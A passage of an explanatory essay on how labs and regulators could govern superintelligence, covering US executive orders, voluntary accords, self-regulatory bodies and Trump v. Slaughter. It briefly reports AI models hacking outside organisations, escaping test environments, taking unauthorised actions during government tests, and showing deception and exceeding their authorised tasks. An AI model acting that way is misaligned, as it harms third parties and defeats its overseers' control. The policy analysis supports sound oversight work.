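# Regulating superintelligence: what labs and regulators would need from each other

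## What superintelligence would ask of a regulator

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. Several companies are trying to build it. Governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union are deciding what law, if any, should govern these efforts, and how closely officials and companies should work together on its safety.

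The term "superintelligence" has a much looser official use in the United States. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order applies the new name to whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). An American document about "SI" may therefore concern ordinary software, such as a spam filter.

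A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called labs. A lab has a working model some time before the public gets it, and its staff may already be using it to write code, run experiments or help design the next model. Using a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, is called internal deployment. The leading labs also publish safety frameworks, written policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

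### What a regime has to do

Suppose a city wants to prevent food poisoning in its restaurants. Its health department has to know which restaurants exist and what happens in their kitchens. It also needs a hygiene code and inspectors who visit kitchens to check that they follow it. If an inspector finds a warm fridge, they need the power to make the owner fix it. If customers are already falling ill, the department has to be able to close the kitchen that evening and hold the hearing later.

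Any regime for regulating superintelligence has five jobs: to learn what the labs are building, set a safety standard, check whether each lab meets it, compel correction when one does not, and act in an emergency. Compelling correction usually means issuing a corrective order, which is a regulator's binding instruction to a company to fix a specified safety failing. Each job depends on the ones before it. A regulator cannot check a model it does not know about, and labs can treat a standard as optional if nobody can enforce it.

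Lawmakers have a fairly small stock of tools for these jobs:

- Disclosure rules make a company publish facts about its product and leave everyone else to act on them. Food labels work this way.
- In an audit, an outsider checks what the company claims, as an accountant checks a firm's books. For AI the outsider may be a government body or an independent evaluator, an organisation outside the lab that tests its models or checks its safety claims. Pre-release review is testing of this kind before the public can use the model.
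- Liability leaves a company free to act and makes it pay for harm afterwards. A shop that leaves a wet floor unmarked pays for the customer's broken hip.
- Under licensing, nobody may start until an authority has agreed. Drivers and surgeons know this one.
- Prohibition removes the choice altogether. Many countries ban asbestos in new buildings, however careful the builder.

The tools make very different demands on the state. A disclosure rule needs only a few officials, because the company writes the disclosures and the public judges them. Liability needs courts, a harm that money can repair, and a defendant rich enough to pay. Audits and licences need people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe enough, and such people are hard to find in any government.

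Three public bodies already do parts of this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models and helps write standards. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studies the risks of advanced AI and tests models for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

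Of the three, only the EU AI Office can order a company to do anything. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, lists CAISI's tasks in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and describes both the standards and the agreements with developers as voluntary. Those agreements allow American officials to test models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, whose partnerships date from 2024, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

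### Why this case is hard

The science of kitchen safety is old and public, but the company that trained a frontier model holds most of what is known about it and employs most of the people who can make sense of it. Economists call this information asymmetry. The regulated firm knows much more than the regulator about what it makes and how safe it is, just as a used-car seller knows more about the car than the buyer does.

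In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government justified creating the institute partly by arguing that governments need "their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise". The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, hired from the industry to get that expertise. It says its recruits include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it lists "priority access to top models" as one of its advantages.

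Both are sensible answers to information asymmetry, but they also create a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Capture can happen without bribes, because an official who came from a lab, may return to one, and depends on labs for the access she needs to do her job has many reasons to adopt their views. Companies can also press for rules that only they can afford to follow, which keeps smaller rivals out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company's advocacy of regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture.

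A regulator's mandate can pull it towards industry even before any regulatory capture. According to NIST, CAISI's duties include serving as industry's main point of contact in the government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. CAISI may also lose some of its experts. In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

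Regulation that starts when a product is sold would also come too late for a frontier model. Product regulation tends to begin at the sale because an unsold car at the factory endangers nobody. But a frontier model can do damage before its release. An employee can misuse it, a thief can copy it, or the model can take harmful actions in the computer systems that staff have connected it to. It can also speed up the research that produces its successor. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited to a parliamentary committee on November 30, 2026, UK AISI wrote that labs increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

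A law that applied only once a model was released would miss all of this. Officials have started to look at the stages before a model reaches customers. NIST has announced a document on "incident readiness and response" that covers training and evaluation.

AI capabilities also change faster than rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders judged the risks of the AI systems of the time to be in line with those of other internet technologies. Three and a half years later UK AISI told the prime minister that, unless something changed, AI might outrun people's ability "to oversee and control" it, though the institute said it was highly uncertain. A precise rule, such as one that names a particular test or an amount of computing power, can be out of date before legislators vote on it. A vague one, such as a duty to take reasonable care, lasts longer but leaves companies guessing what it requires and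 gives inspectors little to measure.

Some failures may also be impossible to undo. Airlines became safe in part because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules before the next one. That method works only if people survive a failure and can act on what they learn from it. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or if people lost the ability to switch a system off, regulators might have no chance to correct the rules afterward. Even the theft of a model could be permanent, since nobody can recall every copy.

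How much weight this deserves depends on how likely such failures are, and people who have studied the question disagree widely. Plenty of AI harm is ordinary and recoverable. Burnham told the same committee there was evidence that AI had played a part in a cyberattack that forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Governments can study attacks like these and tighten the rules afterwards. People who expect most AI failures to be like this can reasonably prefer to change the law as problems arise, but those who see even a few per cent chance of an irreversible failure will want much of the regulatory system in place beforehand.

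Setting the standard would also be difficult. A hygiene code can specify a fridge temperature because scientists know how bacteria grow. But UK AISI wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for AI systems substantially more capable than today's. A regulator can require a lab to show that its model is safe, but nobody can currently tell the lab how to do so.

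### What each side needs from the other

The regulator has more obvious needs than the lab does, including test results, access to models, and people who can interpret both. A legal demand can produce the documents, but it is a poor way to find out which tests an engineer doesn't trust.

The labs' needs are easier to miss because companies usually complain about regulators. A lab commits money and computing power to a new model long before it can sell the model, so it wants to know early what it will have to prove and to whom. It also wants its rivals to face the same rules, because safety work takes time and a company that does it alone may fall behind. Amodei calls the result of this pressure a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

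In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). A firm that fears being overtaken would behave this way, accepting a short delay on its own and a longer one if its competitors had to wait too. Competition may not be the whole explanation, because Amodei also said that the 14 days could grow over time.

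In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that set out the plan, Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers being "willing (or required)" to withhold it at signs of trouble. The state has little to do if it relies on developers' willingness, but that willingness can disappear under commercial pressure. A requirement still applies under that pressure, but someone in government then has to be able to tell when something looks wrong.

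Regulators depend on labs more than the reverse. A lab can keep building without a regulator, but a regulator that lacks the labs' knowledge can do little except forbid things or approve them without scrutiny.

### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

OpenAI set out much of this problem early, in *Governance of superintelligence*, which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT launched. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Because the risks might include threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, they wrote that "we can’t just be reactive", and they made three proposals.

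The leading developers should coordinate. Major governments might set up a single project for many of these developers to join, or the developers might agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year.

The world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deploy their systems, and set security requirements. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of this regime, and individual countries could then put it into law.

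Researchers also had to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which the three men called an open research question.

They argued that companies and open-source projects working below the threshold should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They also opposed trying to stop superintelligence altogether, saying this would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

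Some parts of the proposal have held up better than others. The yearly limit on capability growth closely resembles what Amodei, the head of a rival company, argued in September 2026, that labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models. UK AISI's letter suggests that the research question is still open. But OpenAI didn't explain how the world would get from the voluntary step to the compulsory ones. It gave no dates, no trigger, and no reason why companies comfortable with the voluntary step would accept the next one.

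Much of the current debate is about whether anyone should close that gap, and who should have the power to compel it. There are four main positions.

Supporters of voluntary cooperation want labs and officials to share tests and expertise by agreement. They would add at most a light-touch law that mainly requires disclosure and lets each company set its own level of safety. Some also want federal law to preempt, or displace, state law on the same matter. In its 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Trump administration credits American leadership in AI partly to its refusal of "overly burdensome regulation".

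Others would give the work to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. One has regulated American stockbrokers for decades. Advocates of binding statute want legislators to set the duties themselves and let a public regulator inspect labs and issue corrective orders. The most restrictive camp would require a licence to build superintelligence, or ban building it altogether.

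## The case for voluntary cooperation and light rules

Supporters of voluntary cooperation argue first that a precise rule may soon be out of date. The legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) give an example in *Radical Optionality*. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to control home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once.

They give a closer example from California. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a state-of-the-art reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar complaint about Congress's own work, saying technological progress had "rendered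 obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Rules can also do harm by preventing good things. The standard example is nuclear power. On this account, regulators made it too expensive to compete, and hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power would have prevented. Nobody holds hearings about these deaths, so officials have little reason to count them. Free-market writers such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, want "permissionless innovation" for AI. Developers could build without asking permission, and the state would enforce existing laws and help industry write voluntary standards.

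Supporters of light rules also argue that if American rules slow American labs, Chinese labs will take the lead and the world will be no safer. President Trump describes AI as a race with one winner and no "second place". Winter and Bullock, who want more preparation than Trump does, accept part of the argument. They expect that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue AI research if democracies restricted theirs.

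Labs have their own reasons to avoid a disaster, even without a regulator, because frightening customers, investors and insurers would hurt their business. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, and it now faces a class action in California over the breach. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

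### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration put this view into practice on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed an executive order to vet top AI models, six months after an order aimed at state AI laws. He had postponed signing a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he worried it could weaken America's technological edge, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the signed order gives officials 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the earlier version.

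The testing part of the order is about cyberattacks. The White House gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order avoids SB 1047's mistake of setting a threshold based on money or computing power.

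It also assigns nobody to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would resist human control. The Commerce Department, whose CAISI has testing agreements with the labs, has only a consulting role.

A developer with a new model has three options under the order, and can decline all of them:

- It can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
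- If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- It can help officials choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports usually describe them as running up to public release. If trusted partners had a model for three weeks before everyone else, officials could first see it about seven weeks before the public did. The arrangement gives the government that head start. Hospitals, banks and utilities could use a powerful model to find the holes in their software before criminals had anything as good. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share the flaws they find and coordinate the patches.

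The order rules out reading its section on frontier models as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The exclusion applies only to that section, so officials keep whatever powers other laws give them. Later in June, they used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Labs get little legal protection in return for cooperating. The order calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property but creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

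The order relies on ordinary criminal law to deal with people who misuse AI. It directs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. Thierer's version of light regulation similarly punishes people who misuse AI rather than the developers who build it.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to the White House the next day to review it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it.

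What the public knows comes mostly from people briefed on the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described a framework for closed models, whose makers do not release the underlying files. A covered model must be state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Various officials would run the review, with no single agency in charge.

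During the review, the model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. If that is right, the framework would restrict internal deployment, which most earlier proposals did not. But officials also reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. By that stage a lab may have been using the model for months, so the restriction would begin after much of the internal risk had passed.

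The White House had not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It had also declined to say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a model had gone through the new process or one of the earlier case-by-case reviews.

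Secret rules help the companies that have read them. A large lab that attended the briefing can plan its tests and launch date around the review, while a small one can't be sure whether its model qualifies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, were largely missing from the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. Some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

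The advantage may be smaller than they fear. The framework leaves out open-weight models, so their makers also avoid the delay and paperwork, which could help them catch up. The exemption is awkward for the government, though, because it also covers the models Washington worries about most, the open-weight ones from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Even Thierer attacked this voluntary scheme as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it a system of soft compliance. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, she argued that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards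 it used to assess models, and said that companies needed clear rules instead of changing ad hoc instructions.

Officials have offered little in reply. Forlini found it unclear whether they kept the framework private for national security, to avoid outside comment, or for some other reason. Security would justify withholding the NSA's hacking tests, since developers could train their models to pass published tests and attackers could learn what worries the agency. But it is hard to see what an enemy would gain from knowing how the framework defines "state of the art", how long a review takes, or how a company can apply.

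### Self-policing

On September 14 Trump wrote on his social media site that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America had one. He blamed opposition to AI and data centres on a "SICK conspiracy" and said regulation could bankrupt the industry's leaders, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*. In *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, Scribner (2026) counted this as his third rejection of AI safety rules in three days.

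A president can act faster than Congress, which helps in an emergency. But he first has to learn of the emergency, and under voluntary rules people at the labs are often the only ones who could tell him. This safeguard would also last only until that president leaves office.

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a more detailed document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

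Banks and listed companies use similar layers, and a lab that built all four honestly would be safer. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some signatories already did parts of this or had promised to. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the White House announced no penalty for a company that ignores the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

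Trump defended self-policing by saying that it is very hard for an outsider "to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He concluded that officials should leave the job to the people who already understand the models, though people usually treat this gap in knowledge as a reason to build expertise in government.

The signatories disagree about what the accord means. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start", and the text allows for the steps to become law over time.

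### Whether labs restrain themselves

Everything so far depends on labs holding back a dangerous model when no law requires it. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal found that it had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

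OpenAI's decision to delay is real evidence for voluntary cooperation, because it had strong commercial reasons to ship. Rivals were close behind, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. But the Hugging Face breach had put it under unusual scrutiny at the time, so we can infer little from this one decision about what a lab would do if the delay were a year and nobody was watching.

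OpenAI had behaved differently a few months before. The New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff long before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to company emails that the newspaper saw, the executives pressed for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without proper security checks.

Anthropic had committed not to release models without adequate safeguards, and in 2026 it changed that commitment. It could do so because the commitment was its own policy. Supporters of light rules can fairly argue that policies should change as knowledge advances, and that a statute would have kept an outdated promise in force. But the company that decides whether the promise is outdated also profits from dropping it. Outsiders would need to see the evidence behind the change to know whether new knowledge or profit mattered more, and a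 voluntary system gives them no right to see it.

Good intentions also don't guarantee control. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta had disclosed a similar incident, which its testing contractor blamed on a faulty setup. Neither lab wanted or foresaw these incidents, and the self-interest argument covers only the harms that a lab can foresee and would have to pay for.

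But a government tester had the same trouble. In July, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cybersecurity tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. Moving the tests from a company to a public body would not have prevented these accidents, which supports people who doubt that officials would do the job better.

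### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock argue that the most relaxed version of light regulation, in which the state never regulates AI, rests on an unstated prediction that AI's capabilities will stay modest. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, so if AI might become as important to military power as nuclear fission, the state will have to regulate it at some point.

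They still oppose heavy rules now, for the reasons that open this section. They call their alternative radical optionality. A government should avoid overregulating while it builds the knowledge, staff and legal authority to regulate well later, if the need becomes clear. The idea depends on four assumptions:

- There is a real chance within ten years of AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
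- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to handle it.
- A technology of that kind, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions takes years, so the work can't wait until the technology arrives.

The last of these separates them from people who simply want to wait and see. The budget is what makes the proposal "radical". Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5 per cent chance of improving such a transition would repay the money many times over. They would strictly limit only the burden on innovation.

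Their measures are more specific than the name suggests:

- Labs would report sensitive safety information to a federal agency and publish whatever reveals no secrets. Winter and Bullock say that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months.
- Once those duties worked, outside auditors would check whether each lab's safety plan was adequate and whether the lab followed it.
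- Employees could warn a designated agency about a serious danger without fear of losing their jobs, even if their company had broken no law.
- Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider mandate. Governments would also subsidise independent evaluators.
- Officials would write detailed voluntary standards for protecting models from theft, and could make federal contracts conditional on meeting them.
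- Agencies would pay more and hire faster, perhaps with a reserve corps of private experts to call on in an emergency. Britain gives UK AISI roughly ten times what CAISI gets, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.
- Competition authorities would make clear that labs may share safety information with one another, and allied governments would exchange test results.
- An agency would define "frontier model" and update the definition, so that nobody would need a new statute each time the technology moved. Lawmakers could also write if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.
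- Congress would leave state AI laws alone until it had decided on a federal approach to replace them.

Several of these are binding duties. A lab could not opt out of reporting or auditing, so radical optionality is closer to light-touch law than to the Trump administration's informal, voluntary arrangement. It also handles the secrecy problem better than the August framework does, because labs would give officials sensitive facts about a model in confidence while the rules themselves would be public.

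The administration has done some of the things on this list. Officials should learn a good deal about AI and hacking from the NSA's benchmark, and the review process, if labs use it, would give them practice at handling frontier models securely. But the government still learns only what companies choose to share. Winter and Bullock say that almost nobody publicly opposes more testing, yet Congress has treated bills to require it as political gestures with no serious chance of passing.

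Free-market advocates worry that a government that has a power will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously, partly because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials misused wartime powers to punish a company over a contract negotiation. They therefore leave wider emergency powers off their list and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

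Because of this omission, a government that adopted every measure might know early that a model was dangerous, and have excellent people to explain why, but lack any clear power to stop its release. An if-then rule could supply that power in advance, but someone would have to choose now which test result should trigger it. Winter and Bullock would let an agency keep revising that choice. This would make a bad test easier to replace, but officials would still have to notice that it is bad before a model passes it. In the same essay, Winter and Bullock give reasons to doubt that officials would notice in time. They write that institutions tend to react late to exponential change, and they cite the epidemiologists who in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu.

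## The case for an industry body under public supervision

Under Trump's executive order, a lab can decline every part of the government's review. By contrast, US federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for its members and can put those that break them out of business. In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and several of his rivals praised the idea.

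### How FINRA works

FINRA's members pay for it, and a brokerage that dislikes a decision cannot take its money elsewhere. Each firm's fees depend mostly on its revenue, its number of brokers and how much it trades.

FINRA drafts its own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets, must approve them. The SEC publishes the drafts for comment and can rewrite a FINRA rule on its own initiative. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) illustrates the division of labour with FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires each firm to set up a system for supervising its brokers. FINRA punishes a firm that has no proper system, while the SEC punishes it for breaking the securities laws themselves.

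FINRA's examiners visit member firms, and they visit the riskier ones more often. FINRA has no subpoena power, but it can demand records and testimony as a condition of membership, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

When examiners find a violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal to a higher committee inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Brokerages fear expulsion because a firm outside FINRA cannot legally carry on its business, whereas a lab that left an ordinary trade association could keep operating.

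The US Constitution, though, limits how much government power a private regulator can hold. On that basis, the federal appeals court in Washington found in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI industry body might likewise have to wait for government review before it could shut out a dangerous lab.

An industry body's main advantage for AI is that it could bind every lab to the same rule at once. This would ease the competitive pressure on labs that spend longer on safety, which Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a collective action problem. Anthropic cited this pressure when it changed its release commitment, saying that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". An industry body could also pay its testers market wages, which government pay scales don't allow.

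### The Hassabis framework

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed that the United States create a standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would need a large budget to hire first-rate researchers and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing. Most of the money would come from industry.

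The industry body would decide which models count as frontier models by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks. The review could cover any model above them, open or closed, American or foreign. Start-ups and universities working below the thresholds would be exempt.

The tests would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields, with federal agencies and national laboratories helping where national security is involved. They could also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails, and check that a model reasons in text that people can read. The tests in Trump's order cover only cyberattacks. Hassabis suggests updating the body's tests perhaps every quarter. The labs would help write the early ones. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass.

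At first, labs would share models voluntarily, for review "up to 30 days before release". Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording reads as a maximum. The framework does not require labs to submit models they never plan to release. Hassabis would only encourage labs to keep their systems secure, vet key staff and put enough money into safety research.

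Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis specifies when the tests would become mandatory, which OpenAI's 2023 proposal did not, but he doesn't say who would judge that they work. If the labs had votes on the board, they would be voting on whether to make the tests mandatory for themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told reporters he understood the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also asked for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

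Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who has usually opposed anything like a licence, thought it better than direct government regulation, according to Kahn. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on an American-led body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous.

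The labs had a practical reason to want a new regulator. Officials had just used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to one of its own at the government's request. Both companies thought these demands excessive. With a standing regulator, they would at least know the procedure in advance.

### The Treasury's version

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026). The new regulator would report to the SEC. AI companies and the Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking would have a larger part in setting safety standards. It was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it,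 and what exactly the SEC would do.

The SEC looks like an odd supervisor for AI labs, but Kahn points out that no other federal agency has explicit authority from Congress to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That authority concerns the securities business, however, and a lab that sold shares to the public would come under the SEC's disclosure rules without becoming a brokerage. A president could set up an AI body by executive order and invite the labs to join. But FINRA's power comes from compulsory membership, and Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to require labs to join an AI body.

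Trump administration officials drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, and circulated it inside the administration. The order then stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By early December 2026 the White House had not announced a new version. The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September instead leaves the checking to each company's own auditor and board.

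Accounts of the Treasury plan also conflict. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) describes a body that would report to a Treasury official rather than the SEC. He thinks the plan has the same flaw either way.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026. A new AI regulator would too, and the president could fire whoever ran it. Labs that want rules therefore have reason to fear the regulator, since a president could use it against a company he disliked or order it to leave a favoured one alone.

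In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and said her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with him 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal.

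The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the people who exercise it for him must answer to him, and voters then know whom to blame. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. An AI regulator that issued corrective orders would do much the same, and a president could almost certainly fire its head at will. Gadinis is therefore right about the kind of agency that worries him most.

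His "every federal agency" goes further than the ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to define the limits of executive power and said that some offices Congress creates may have none. A federal body that only published research or voluntary standards might therefore fall outside the rule. The law firm Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) lists protection from dismissal for civil servants and lower-ranking officers among the open questions, though the firm expects new challenges to it. The power to dismiss an official is also narrower than the power to change the law. The Senate would still have to confirm a permanent successor, who would have to follow the same statute.

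The Federal Reserve is an exception, but Congress could not protect an AI regulator by housing it there. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices upheld the legal protection of the Fed's governors because of the country's long tradition of independent monetary policy. They added that Congress may not give the Fed regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

Political control has already affected CAISI, the government's main AI testing office. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice to lead the office, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months.

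A FINRA for AI would be partly shielded from presidential control. The SEC's commissioners answer to the president, who could press them to reject a safety rule, but he could not directly fire the private body's engineers for an inconvenient test result. This protection shrinks as the government takes more control of the body. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated a nominally private regulator of auditors, whose board members the SEC appoints, as part of the government. Letting officials choose the AI body's directors would make it more accountable to the public, but also easier for a president to control.

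### Standards and auditors

Gadinis prefers a model borrowed from accounting, in which an independent board would set requirements for frontier labs and auditors would check that each lab had met them.

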